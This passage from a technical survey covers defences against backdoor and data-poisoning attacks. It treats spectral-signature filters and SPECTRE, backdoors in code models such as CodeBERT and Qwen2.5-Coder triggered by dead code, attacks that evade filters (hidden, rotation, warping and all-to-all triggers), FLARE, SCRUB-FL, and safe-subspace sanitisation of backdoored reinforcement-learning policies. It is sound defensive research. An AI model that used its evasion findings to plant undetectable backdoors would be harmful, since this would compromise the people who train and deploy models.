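No single value of k suits both of the following attacks. In a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned pictures, SPECTRE worked well up to about k = 55 and could fail completely at k = 60. In a 2-way pixel attack with 31 poisoned pictures, it needed a k of at least 85. The second attack is weak evidence for a large k, though, because it succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without a defence.

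The trainer cannot see which k catches the most poison, so Hayase and colleagues have her choose it using a score she can compute. For each k, she runs SPECTRE and sets aside the samples it would remove. She computes the covariance of the remaining samples, uses it to whiten the whole class, including the samples she set aside, and takes the mean quantum entropy score. She then chooses the k with the highest mean. She does the whitening and scoring in the same space for every k, the one spanned by the largest number of directions she is willing to consider, so that the means are comparable.

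In the opening example, if the filter has removed the poison, the remaining samples have a vertical variance of 1. Whitening the full class with the covariance of the remaining samples leaves its vertical variance at about 4, and the mean score is also about 4. If the filter has removed samples at random, the remaining samples still have a vertical variance of 4. Whitening then reduces the full class's vertical variance to about 1, which hides the poison, and the mean score is about 1. A high mean score therefore suggests that the filter removed the right samples.

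This compares two fixed values of k, the selection rule and the best k for each attack, chosen with knowledge of the poisoned samples:

| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Selection rule | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

To identify the target class in step 1, the trainer applies the same rule to every class and chooses the one with the highest mean score. This identified the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%, the only attacks on which Hayase and colleagues tested it. However, the rule always selects a class, so a trainer with clean data would still discard samples from one. She also has to guess the number of poisoned samples. In three of the pixel attacks, removing more samples than were poisoned hardly changed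 how much of the poison SPECTRE caught, so guessing too high mostly means losing clean data.

The downloader faces a different problem when he chooses the dimension of his safe subspace, because he has clean data to start from.

### More directions without whitening: the case of code models

Another way to find a hidden direction is to keep the original covariance but score samples along several top singular vectors instead of one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, did this for models that read a function and predict its name. Each trigger was a piece of dead code, such as a print statement behind a condition that is always false, so it never ran and left the program's behaviour unchanged. Using one singular vector did not work well enough, but using several revealed almost all the poisoned samples. Because such a model can output a sequence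 of words, they could not divide the data by class and had to search the whole training set at once. This probably leaves more directions in which ordinary variation is larger than the variation caused by the poison.

In this line of work, k is the number of singular vectors in the score itself. Later studies mostly settled on k = 10, and Le and colleagues examined that choice in October 2025. They varied three settings:

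- **Number of singular vectors.** They tried 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50.
- **Source of the representations.** They used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models pre-trained on code.
- **Share of samples removed.** They removed either 10% or 15%.

They ran all 28 combinations against three types of trigger at three poisoning rates, a total of 252 experiments. As noted in the previous section, the usual setting was often not the best one. The effect of k depended on how much of the data was poisoned. The table gives average attack success rates after filtering and retraining, with 95% confidence intervals.

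| Share of data poisoned | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

Le and colleagues conclude that a large k suits low poisoning rates and a small k suits high ones. The advice for low rates has strong support and agrees with what Hayase and colleagues found, since a small amount of poison lies far down the list of directions. The advice for high rates is doubtful because the intervals in the lower two rows overlap almost entirely. At those rates, neither range of k worked well on average.

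To use the rule, a defender has to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned. Le and colleagues suggest inferring this from the model's BLEU score on the test data, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely generated text matches a reference. If the test data come from the same poisoned source, a backdoored model reproduces the attacker's fixed description exactly and scores higher than it should. A clean model scored 17.7, while models scored between 17.4 and 19.5 with 1% of the data poisoned, about 21 to 22 with 5%, and about 26 with 10%. A score well above the published one therefore suggests heavy poisoning. If the score is ordinary, the defender should assume light poisoning, if any, and choose a large k.

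This check needs few resources and no knowledge of which samples are poisoned. But it works only if the test data contain poison and someone has published a reliable score for the same model and task. It also gives the least guidance on what to do when it signals possible poisoning, because there is so little evidence for a small k.

The share of clean samples in the remaining data predicted success better than recall did (rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31). But a defender cannot use it to choose k either, because calculating it requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

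Le and colleagues then tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, on data with 1% poison. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for one type of trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but the rate for the third stayed at 100%. So a large k is not always enough, even at a low poisoning rate. This may be partly because the leading directions reflect properties of ordinary code. With representations from CodeBERT, the poisoned samples that the filter missed were longer than the ones it caught, while with representations from CodeT5 they were shorter. None of the 28 settings included whitening, which is meant for this problem.

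### What theory says about robust whitening

Hayase and colleagues had a guarantee for their covariance estimator but none for the defence as a whole. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied one. They assume that clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution and that, after whitening by the clean covariance, the poisoned group has a variance of at most ξ in any direction, where ξ is less than 1. Let ρ be the distance between the two means after whitening, so that it counts clean standard deviations along the line that separates the groups. Their theorem states that for any whole number m, if

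ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

and there are enough samples, then with a probability of at least 90% filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε^m. Both constants depend on m. With m = 3, for example, a share of 5% would fall to about 0.0125% times the constant.

The proof starts from the robust estimate, which is close enough to the clean covariance that whitening with it makes the clean variance nearly equal in all directions. The rank-one term from the poison is then the main departure from equality. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how much eigenvectors change when a matrix changes slightly, limits the angle between the top direction and the line between the means. When that angle is small, only the tail of the poisoned group's bell curve can fall below the threshold.

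Tran and colleagues' lemma requires a separation of √(6/ε) standard deviations, measured in the direction where the data vary most. In the opening example that is about 110 units, while the poison lies only 8 away. The new condition measures distance after whitening, which removes the effect of the horizontal spread. The required distance also grows more slowly as the poison becomes rarer. When ε drops from 5% to 1%, the distance in the older lemma more than doubles, while √log(1/ε) rises by about a quarter. Part of this gain comes from assuming Gaussian data, whose tails are much thinner than the worst case the older lemma allows for. Because Wang and colleagues do not give the value of c, a trainer cannot check whether her data meet the condition.

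The proof covers only the limit α = ∞, where the score uses the top direction alone. This version of the score missed 118 of 500 pictures in the experiment above. That result is consistent with the theorem, because the poisoned pictures varied more widely than clean ones in many directions, which the condition on ξ rules out.

Wang and colleagues also prove that robust estimation is necessary in some cases. They construct clean data that vary widely in every direction but one, and place all the poison along that one. Without whitening, the top direction is almost perpendicular to the poison, so the filter removes only clean samples and the poisoned share rises. If the trainer whitens with the ordinary covariance, all directions have equal variance, so the top one is arbitrary.

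The theorem requires on the order of d²/ε³ samples, which is about 8 million for 32 dimensions and ε = 5%. The paper's own experiments had far fewer, because they studied federated learning, where the server sees one average representation from each participating device, and only 50 devices took part in each round.

Those experiments also revealed a weakness in using SPECTRE alone. If training never stops, the few poisoned contributions that SPECTRE misses in each round add up, an effect Wang and colleagues call backdoor leakage. With 15% of the devices malicious, the attack success rate under SPECTRE eventually reached 99% on handwritten characters and 76% on CIFAR-10.

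Their remedy, shadow learning, trains two models. The first learns from all the data, and its prediction is used unless it is the target label, in which case the second model classifies the input. The second model learns only from filtered data and stops training early, before it can pick up the backdoor from any remaining poison. Shadow learning reduced the attack success rate to 0.7% on the handwritten characters and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. With 45% of the devices malicious, the rates were 5% and 19%.

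## Which attacks leave no usable spectral signature?

Every filter that removes suspicious training samples assumes latent separability, meaning that within a class, the poisoned samples lie apart from the clean ones in the network's representation. Whitening helps when ordinary variation hides a gap between the two groups, but no outlier score can separate them if they have the same distribution.

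A backdoor can work without such a gap. To classify a plane with a grey pixel as a bird, the network only has to score it highly for "bird", as it does real birds. Training could therefore move the marked planes in among the birds. Hayase and colleagues suspected that something like this happened in the attacks that SPECTRE missed.

Most of the evidence on evasion comes from papers that propose a new attack and test existing defences against it. Much of it dates from 2020 to 2022 and may not apply to newer networks, although 2025 experiments by Abad and colleagues support the same conclusion. Several of the older tests also departed from the original method, either by examining a network that the attacker had trained or by comparing scores without removing samples and retraining.

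### Hidden triggers

In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned pictures have correct labels and show no trigger, so a person checking the training set sees nothing wrong. The attacker reveals the trigger only when using the backdoor. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, using a binary classifier for each pair. After poisoning, the classifier still classified 98.2% of clean pictures correctly. On source-class pictures with the trigger, its accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean classifier.

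For each pair, they mixed 100 poisoned pictures with 800 clean ones from the target class and had the spectral filter remove the 135 with the highest scores. They specified which class was poisoned, which a real trainer would not know. The filter removed no poisoned pictures for eight of the ten pairs, and removed 55 and 8 for the other two.

Removing 135 pictures at random would have caught about 15 of the 100 poisoned ones. The filter caught none, so the poisoned pictures must have been closer to the class average, along the top singular vector, than many of the clean ones. Removing only clean pictures raised the poisoned share from 11% to 13%. Even for the best pair, 45 poisoned pictures remained. In a separate experiment, 50 poisoned pictures were enough to reduce accuracy on triggered pictures to about 60%, so the backdoor would probably have partly survived.

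In the main set-up, the defender starts from AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and retrains only its last layer. The representations that feed this layer don't change, so training cannot amplify the trigger in them, which puts the filter at a disadvantage. Reusing a network in this way is common, and the result is a warning for anyone who does it, but it is weaker evidence about training a whole network.

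Saha and colleagues found that the attack weakened when the defender retrained more layers. Accuracy on triggered pictures was 50% with one layer retrained and 65% with three, but they did not report a filter test with three layers retrained. They also could not test SPECTRE, which appeared a year later and might have exposed some of this poison.

### Rotation triggers

A trigger does not have to add anything to an image. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation by a fixed angle as the trigger, so the network misclassified a stop sign only when the sign was rotated. Their test of the spectral filter closely follows the original method and assumes an attacker who controls only the data.

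The filter's results were inconsistent. On a German traffic-sign dataset with 0.3% of the data poisoned, it removed about 75% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded about 42% of the time. It also discarded 18% of the clean images. On a face-recognition dataset with 0.1% of the data poisoned, it removed 4% of the poison at an angle of 45 degrees and 40% at 90 degrees.

The last figure averages very different outcomes. In three of five runs the filter found no poison, so it must have found all of it in the other two. Wu and colleagues plotted runs that differed only in the random seed, and the poisoned samples formed a clearly separate group in only some of them. Whether a dataset leaves a spectral signature thus depends partly on chance during training. Training several networks and removing every sample flagged using any of them might work better, but it would multiply the computation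 and discard more clean data.

The filter test also used much more poison than the attack needed. With only four pictures poisoned, or 0.01% of the traffic-sign data, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time. Earlier experiments suggest that the filter would work poorly with so few poisoned pictures.

SPECTRE's results also vary between datasets when the training data are distilled. A filter that removes whole samples may be poorly suited to such data, because one synthetic image can combine features of many clean and poisoned originals.

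### Tests on a network the attacker trained

Some attacks distort the whole image so slightly that people rarely notice. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021; not the Tran who proposed spectral signatures) does this by warping the image. Forty people who had learned how the attack works still misjudged 28% of the images they saw, and the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10.

To test for a spectral signature, they took 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped pictures and plotted each group's inner products with the top singular vector. The two histograms overlapped completely, so they concluded that the filter could not remove the poisoned samples. They did not run the filter or retrain a network. They acknowledge that this defence does not match their threat model, in which the attacker trains the network and delivers it finished. They measured the overlap in the attacker's network, whereas a trainer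 using the filter would examine representations from a network she had trained herself.

Other attacks compute a different trigger for every input, so the poisoned samples share no fixed pattern. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) presents one that also lets the attacker choose any target label at the time of use. Its histograms for 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples on each of several datasets also overlap, and the attacker had again trained the network.

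Another problem with their test is that they took the direction from a small set of clean samples. As the two-dimensional example at the start showed, poisoned samples can look average along the leading direction of the clean data but still stand out along the leading direction of the mixed data. Doan and colleagues also showed that their triggers work on a new network trained from scratch on the poisoned data, with almost 100% success on CIFAR-10. It would have been better to test the filter on such a network.

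More recent work has the same weakness. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied input-dependent triggers in simulated quantum circuits that learn to classify small pictures, again with an attacker who controls the training. On handwritten digits, they report an outlier score of 0.101 for their attack, against 0.122 for a clean reference and between 0.168 and 0.288 for three older attacks. They conclude that their attack defeats spectral signatures, but one score per attack does not show how many poisoned samples a filter would catch. Two of the older attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on these circuits, so a raised score in this experiment did not indicate a working backdoor.

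Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, tested warping and input-dependent triggers under fairer conditions, in which the attacker only supplies data and the defender trains the network. One of their filters was activation clustering, which splits the pictures in each class into two groups by their representations in the last hidden layer and treats the smaller group as poisoned. When all the poisoned pictures had the same target label, this method found 90% of those with warping and 99% of those with input-dependent triggers. After retraining, the warping attack's success rate fell from 97.8% to 0.9%.

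Activation clustering relies on the same kind of separation as the spectral filter, so these results suggest that both triggers can leave a usable trace in a network the defender trains, whatever the histograms from the attacker's network look like.

### Poison in every class

Changing the labels mattered more than changing the trigger. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives poisoned pictures from each class the label of the next class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker labels them at random, because the only aim is to make the network wrong. Both attacks spread the poison over every class. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures that the filters found when 10% of the data was poisoned. The third column shows the best result for each attack from five existing filters, including activation clustering.

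| Trigger and labels | Activation clustering | Best of five filters | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target label | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch, all-to-all | 0.0% | 20.4% | 100% |
| Patch, untargeted | 0.7% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Warping, one target label | 90.4% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Warping, all-to-all | 0.0% | 13.1% | 95.8% |
| Warping, untargeted | 0.3% | 8.8% | 80.5% |
| Input-dependent, one target label | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
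| Input-dependent, all-to-all | 0.0% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Input-dependent, untargeted | 0.0% | 9.7% | 99.4% |

Hou and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of the task. With one target label, the trigger alone determines the answer, so the network learns the backdoor quickly. In an all-to-all attack, the network must still recognise the original object to know which label comes next. When they plotted the representations layer by layer, the patched pictures in the all-to-all attack were separate from the clean ones in early and middle layers, but much less so in the deep layers that spectral filters usually examine. For warping with all-to-all labels, most layers showed no clear gap.

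The tests did not include the spectral signature filter, and the failure of activation clustering does not establish how that filter would have performed. In an all-to-all attack, the poisoned examples in each class come from a single other class, as they did in the 2018 experiments where the spectral filter mostly worked.

Activation clustering failed against the patch with all-to-all labels, possibly because it correctly separated the clean and poisoned pictures in one class and then discarded the clean ones. It flagged 10% of the clean pictures, which is the share one class contributes to the clean data, and almost none of the poisoned ones. Accuracy after retraining fell by ten percentage points.

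### Searching all the layers

Hou and colleagues' filter, FLARE, still assumes that poisoned samples stand apart from clean ones, but it does not fix the layer in advance. The defender trains a network on all the data, then runs each training picture through it. For each picture, FLARE records how unusual the most extreme activation is in each channel of each hidden layer and joins these values into one vector. It then compresses the vectors to a few dimensions and divides the training set into two clusters.

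Clean pictures tend to cluster by class, which could make them harder to separate from poisoned ones. FLARE therefore drops the last layers one at a time until the clean pictures form one large cluster. It then removes whichever of the two final clusters stays intact over the wider range of density thresholds, since pictures with the same trigger should be packed tightly together.

On CIFAR-10, FLARE detected more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean ones. With no poison in the data it flagged 0.01%, so it avoids the fixed loss of clean data caused by the spectral filter's removal rule. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it flagged 2.9% of an unpoisoned dataset. After retraining, the attack success rate was close to a clean network's in almost every case. It was still 64% in one untargeted attack, but a clean network also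 misclassified 70% of images with that trigger.

These gains come with some costs and conditions:

- **Computation.** FLARE may have to repeat the compression and clustering of the whole training set many times while it decides which layers to drop.
- **Architecture.** It uses statistics from batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers that many other networks lack.
- **Threshold.** One setting decides when the large cluster counts as stable. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well, but 0.04 made FLARE discard 34% of the clean pictures in a clean-label attack, and 0.05 made it discard 41% in an all-to-all attack. A trainer would notice losses of that size, but would not know which value to use instead.
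- **Amount of poison.** The main experiments poisoned 10% of the data, far more than many attacks need. Hou and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that the separation may shrink when the share is low.

### Spectral scores as one stage of a pipeline

A filter that misses some poison can still be useful if a later step does not depend on catching every sample. *SCRUB-FL*, the 2026 defence for federated learning, uses spectral scores in this way. Each participating device flags suspicious samples with spectral scores and also with activation clustering, which is meant to catch poison that does not stand out along the top direction.

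The device then trains a small generative network to imitate the flagged samples and sends that network's weights, not the samples, to the server. The server combines the generators it receives and, once the shared model is trained, uses them to produce pictures that resemble triggered ones. It then trains the model to give every class the same probability on these pictures while still classifying clean ones correctly. The spectral stage only needs to flag enough poisoned samples for the generator to learn what the trigger looks like.

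*SCRUB-FL* reports a best-case attack success rate of 3.88% and clean accuracy above 91% in tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with up to 40% of the devices malicious. Every device has to train an extra network, and the server still needs some clean reference samples.

The defence also assumes that malicious devices poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including training a generator on their own suspicious samples. An attacker could instead send a generator trained on harmless pictures. And if neither detector can find the poisoned samples, just as the spectral filter missed most of the hidden-trigger poison, the generators will learn mainly from clean samples and the server will have little of the trigger to unlearn.

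## How does a safe subspace disarm a backdoored policy without retraining it?

Every filter described so far needs the training data and a chance to retrain, and the downloader has neither. But however well the attacker hid the poison, he still has to show the policy a trigger while it is in use, and safe-subspace sanitisation tries to remove the trigger then. Bharti and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and proved a limit on how much the downloader can lose.

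### One triggered step can be enough

The proof measures a policy by its value. At each time step, the policy chooses an action for the current state, and the agent collects a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The value is the expected sum of these rewards after a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The highest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case.

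The attacker starts from an optimal policy, leaves it unchanged on all the states it normally visits, and can make it do anything elsewhere. Clean states vary little in the complement of the safe subspace, so moving an observation along a direction in the complement soon takes it outside the states the policy normally visits. Bharti and colleagues call a trigger that lies entirely in the complement a subspace trigger. The trigger may change from step to step and depend on everything that has happened so far.

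They illustrate the attack with a small example in which the states are points in a plane and the horizontal axis is the safe subspace. The agent starts at a point F on this axis. If it goes right, it earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it goes left, it earns nothing at first but then collects rewards worth γ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 99 when γ = 0.99.

At point F, the optimal policy goes left. The backdoored policy does too, but it goes right at B, a point directly above F that the agent never reaches in clean play. On the first step, the attacker adds a vertical trigger, so the agent at F perceives B and goes right. It can then never get back to the better path, even if the attacker does nothing more. The first reward is higher than usual, so an owner who watches only immediate rewards would notice nothing wrong. Projecting the observation onto the horizontal axis turns B back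 into F, so the backdoored policy goes left.

### The algorithm

The downloader does the following:

1. Run the downloaded policy for n episodes in an environment he trusts, and take one observed state from each.
2. Centre these states, compute their covariance matrix and build the projection onto its top d eigenvectors.
3. From then on, subtract the mean from every observation, project it, add the mean back and give the result to the unchanged policy.

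Bharti and colleagues assume a mean of zero to simplify the mathematics, and say that the method extends directly to nonzero means. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) apply the defence to policies that control mobile-phone networks, and write out the step that subtracts the mean.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, where the mean was (2, 1), the trigger (2, −2) turns the clean point (5, 4) into the observation (7, 2). Subtracting the mean gives (5, 1), projecting gives (3, 3), and adding the mean back gives (5, 4), the true state.

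The downloader takes only one state per episode because the proof requires independent samples, and states from the same episode are correlated. In experiments, Bharti and colleagues found that about twice as many correlated states worked equally well.

Because the method changes only the observations, not the hidden activations, it also works when the downloader can query the policy but can't access its internals. In a comparison in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), it is the only earlier defence designed for reinforcement learning that needs neither fine-tuning nor access to the model's parameters.

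### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

- The trigger lies entirely in the complement of the true safe subspace. (A later section deals with triggers that do not.)
- The policy is Lipschitz, which means that its action probabilities cannot change abruptly. If two states are a distance x apart, the changes in the probabilities add up to at most Lx for some constant L.
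- At every time step, the states the agent perceives under attack have an average length of at most B. The attacker may still use a very large trigger now and then.
- Clean states are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. A constant K measures how heavy the tails are. The eigengap, written g here, must also be greater than zero.

The second assumption also restricts the attacker. To switch the policy from certainly going left to certainly going right, he has to lower the probability of left by 1 and raise the probability of right by 1, a total change of 2. His trigger must therefore have a length of at least 2/L, which is why B has to be far enough from F in the example above.

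Let r be the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, or in other words the total variance of clean states outside the safe subspace. Bharti and colleagues prove that, with enough clean samples,

V* − V ≤ L√r/(1 − γ)² + e

where V* is the value of the optimal policy without an attack and V is the value of the sanitised policy under attack. The first term is the approximation error, which remains however many samples the downloader collects. The second, e, is the estimation error, which he can make as small as he likes by collecting more. The bound holds for every trigger that meets the assumptions, so he does not need to know what the trigger looks like or what the backdoor does.

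### Where the loss can come from

The proof splits the loss into three parts. Write P for the projection onto the true safe subspace, which the downloader doesn't know, and P̂ for the projection he estimates from his samples. The total loss is the sum of

1. the value of the original policy in the clean environment, minus its value there with P;
2. its value with P in the clean environment, minus its value with P under attack;
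3. its value with P under attack, minus its value with P̂ under attack.

The first part is the reward lost by projecting clean states. Projection moves a state by its residual, so the action probabilities change by at most L times the residual. A changed action can lose the agent at most all its future reward, which is 1/(1 − γ). Summing the discounted losses over all time steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ). The average squared residual is r, so the average residual is at most √r, which gives a bound of L√r/(1 − γ)².

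The four clean points of the earlier example confirm the last step. Two of them lie on the line, so they have no residual, and the other two each have a squared residual of 2. The average is 1, which is the eigenvalue of the discarded direction.

Projection is linear, so P(s + f) = Ps + Pf, and Pf = 0 because the trigger f lies in the complement of the safe subspace. With the true projection, the policy therefore receives the same input and takes the same actions with or without the trigger, regardless of the trigger's size or timing.

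In practice the downloader has only P̂, whose subspace is slightly tilted relative to the true one, so a little of the trigger gets through. If the estimated line in the two-dimensional example were off by 5 degrees, about 0.25 of the trigger's length of 2.83 would survive. The third part covers this leak, along with the extra distortion of the clean signal. It is at most

LB/(1 − γ)² × ‖P − P̂‖

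where the last factor is the greatest distance between the two projections of any vector of length 1. The bound B appears here because a larger trigger leaks more through the same tilt.

The guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, while no policy can have a value above 100. Suppose L = 0.01, so that a trigger needs a length of at least 200 to reverse a choice the policy makes with certainty. To keep the first term below 10, a tenth of the maximum value, the total discarded variance must be at most 0.01. For raw pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, we can then discard only directions in which clean observations hardly change. If they don't change at all in those directions, r and the approximation error are both zero.

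### How many clean samples the proof requires

To keep the estimation error below e with a probability of at least 1 − p, the theorem requires

n ≥ c × d(D + log(2/p)) × B²L²K⁴ × (‖C‖/g)² / ((1 − γ)⁴e²)

where D is the number of dimensions of the state, C is the covariance of the clean states, ‖C‖ is its largest eigenvalue and c is a fixed constant that Bharti and colleagues do not specify.

A smaller eigengap, g, makes it easier for sampling noise to mix a safe direction with an unsafe one. Like the later analysis of SPECTRE, the proof uses the Davis–Kahan theorem. It bounds the tilt by a multiple of the error in the covariance matrix divided by g. In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the gap is 8. If they were 9 and 8, the gap would be 1, and the downloader would need 64 times as many samples for the same bound.

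The requirement also grows steeply as the agent looks further ahead. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000 if the permitted error e stays the same. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the maximum possible value also rises, from 10 to 100. If the downloader instead permits an error that is a fixed fraction of that maximum, the requirement grows by a factor of 100.

In their abstract, Bharti and colleagues summarise the requirement as D/((1 − γ)⁴e²), which leaves out d. When the safe subspace contains most of the dimensions, the requirement grows roughly with the square of D.

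### The two Atari experiments

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. They created the backdoored policies themselves, training each one to do well in clean play and badly when the trigger appeared.

In Boxing, the policy's state was a list of 32 bytes instead of a picture, with eight bytes taken from the game's memory at each of the last four time steps. One of the 32 is always zero in normal play, and the trigger set it to 255. The policy then made its boxer walk up to the opponent and take the punches without fighting back.

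In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The state was a stack of the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. The trigger was a 6 × 6 square near the top left, though *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describes it as 3 × 3. When the square appeared, the paddle stopped moving and the agent quickly lost its lives.

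Bharti and colleagues show the returns as curves, not in a table. In both games, the trigger sharply reduced returns. The sanitised policy's return under attack rose with the number of clean samples until it matched the original policy's return in clean play. They tried up to 24 samples in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout. Each point on the curves averages four trials of five episodes.

The difference in sample size comes from the number of dimensions kept, not from the theorem. They kept every eigenvector whose eigenvalue was at least 10⁻¹⁰, which gave 24 dimensions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout (the next section discusses this choice). A covariance matrix computed from n samples has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so the downloader needs at least as many samples as the number of dimensions he wants to keep.

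In Boxing, the projection removes the trigger however few clean samples the defender has. The unused byte is zero in every clean sample, so every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue also has a zero in that position, and the projection sets the byte back to zero. A small sample instead harms the policy's play, because it leaves out directions the policy needs. In Breakout, too, the projection would remove the trigger with any number of samples if the pixels under the square never change in clean play.

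The theorem does little to predict the Breakout result. The product dD alone is more than 500 million, and the smallest eigenvalues kept were probably tiny compared with the largest, which would make (‖C‖/g)² enormous. The derivation also assumes that n is much larger than D, but here the two were about equal. The experiments show that the defence can succeed with far fewer samples than the formula seems to require, at least when the trigger sits where clean observations are constant.

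Bharti and colleagues plotted the original policy with and without the trigger, but they plotted the sanitised policy only with it. Someone who downloads a policy that is never attacked would most want to know how the sanitised policy performs without the trigger.

### Later tests

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured all four combinations. They compared the projection with several other defences, including their own, which monitors the policy's action probabilities instead of its inputs. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

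| Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, projected | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |

The projection recovered only about half of the return lost to the trigger in each game. It also reduced the return by 46% to 61% when there was no trigger.

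In Breakout and Seaquest, the projected policy scored about the same with and without the trigger. So the projection seems to have blocked most of the trigger's effect, and nearly all the remaining loss came from damage to clean observations (the first and third parts of the proof). In Space Invaders, however, the projected policy did considerably better with the trigger than without it, and Yu and colleagues do not explain why.

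A shortage of clean data may account for much of the damage. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues computed the projection from ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, which gives at most 20,000 states, many of them nearly identical. If they used the same set-up to measure returns, they could hardly have estimated a subspace of 20,000 dimensions. They were also testing a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Vyas and colleagues, who used up to 32,768 samples in Breakout, report that the sanitised policy scored higher against the square trigger than the clean baseline, although they may have taken that curve from the original experiments. On this evidence, the defence can preserve clean performance, but only if the downloader collects far more data for camera images than "a few days of test driving" might suggest.

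### Computing cost

The method takes about D³ operations once, to find the eigenvectors, and then about D² operations for each observation. In Boxing these figures are about 33,000 and 1,000, which are negligible for a computer. In Breakout they are about 22 trillion and 800 million, and the projection matrix has 800 million entries, which take up more than 3 gigabytes of memory at 32-bit precision.

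Vyas and colleagues report that running the algorithm on Breakout took several days, longer than training the agent, even though the defence is meant to spare the user from retraining. Yu and colleagues needed much less time, presumably because of differences in hardware, code and sample size. Preparing the projection took them 56 minutes, and playing 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes with the projection and 14 minutes without it.

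They also timed two defences, SHINE and BIRD, that reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. SHINE took 6.75 hours in total and BIRD took 1.3, compared with 2.2 for the projection. Both retraining defences raised the triggered return in Breakout above 400. Their retrained policies ran at normal speed, whereas the projection slows down every step the policy takes. The projection's main advantage was therefore that it works on a policy the user cannot modify, since it was neither the fastest nor the most effective defence in these tests.

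The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Uddin and colleagues work with 160 dimensions, so projecting each observation takes about 26,000 operations. When d is much smaller than D, the downloader can save time by storing only the d eigenvectors instead of forming the full matrix.

### Limits of the setting

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, object to the requirement for a trusted environment. They argue that defending a self-driving car would require building a simulator of real roads and traffic, which someone who only uses a policy often lacks the resources to do. A specialised company could build the simulator, but once it is released, attackers can get access to it too. The researchers therefore designed SHINE to work from episodes in which the trigger may already be present.

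This objection applies more strongly to a shared simulator than to the enclosed test track that Bharti and colleagues have in mind. But the track has to resemble the real road. If it has no tunnels or snow, the projection may remove features that the policy needs for driving in those conditions. Bharti and colleagues list the need for clean interactions as a limitation.

Yuan and colleagues also note that the method is only for environments with a discrete set of actions, such as left and right, and the theorem assumes this. The projection itself doesn't use the actions, so the downloader could still apply it to a policy that outputs a steering angle, but without the theorem's guarantee.

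In two-agent games, some backdoors respond to a sequence of the opponent's moves. These moves change the true state of the game, not just what the agent observes. The proof does not cover such attacks because it requires the true state to be the clean one that projection restores. Chen and colleagues therefore class the method as a defence against triggers added to single observations.

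## How many dimensions should the safe subspace keep?

The theorem in the previous section takes d, the number of dimensions in the safe subspace, as given, but a downloader has to choose it. Bharti and colleagues warn that if d is too small, the projection removes information that the policy needs, and if d is too large, the safe subspace includes directions from the complement and part of the trigger gets through. With all D dimensions, the projection returns every observation unchanged and gives no defence.

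### An example with five dimensions

Suppose an observation has five coordinates and the clean data have eigenvalues 10, 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, one along each axis. The total variance is 17.6. The trigger adds 3.6 along the fourth axis and 4.8 along the fifth, so its length is √(3.6² + 4.8²) = 6.

The loss term in the table is the theorem's approximation error, L√r/(1 − γ)², where r is the discarded clean variance. With L = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this error equals 10√r, and no policy can have a value above 10.

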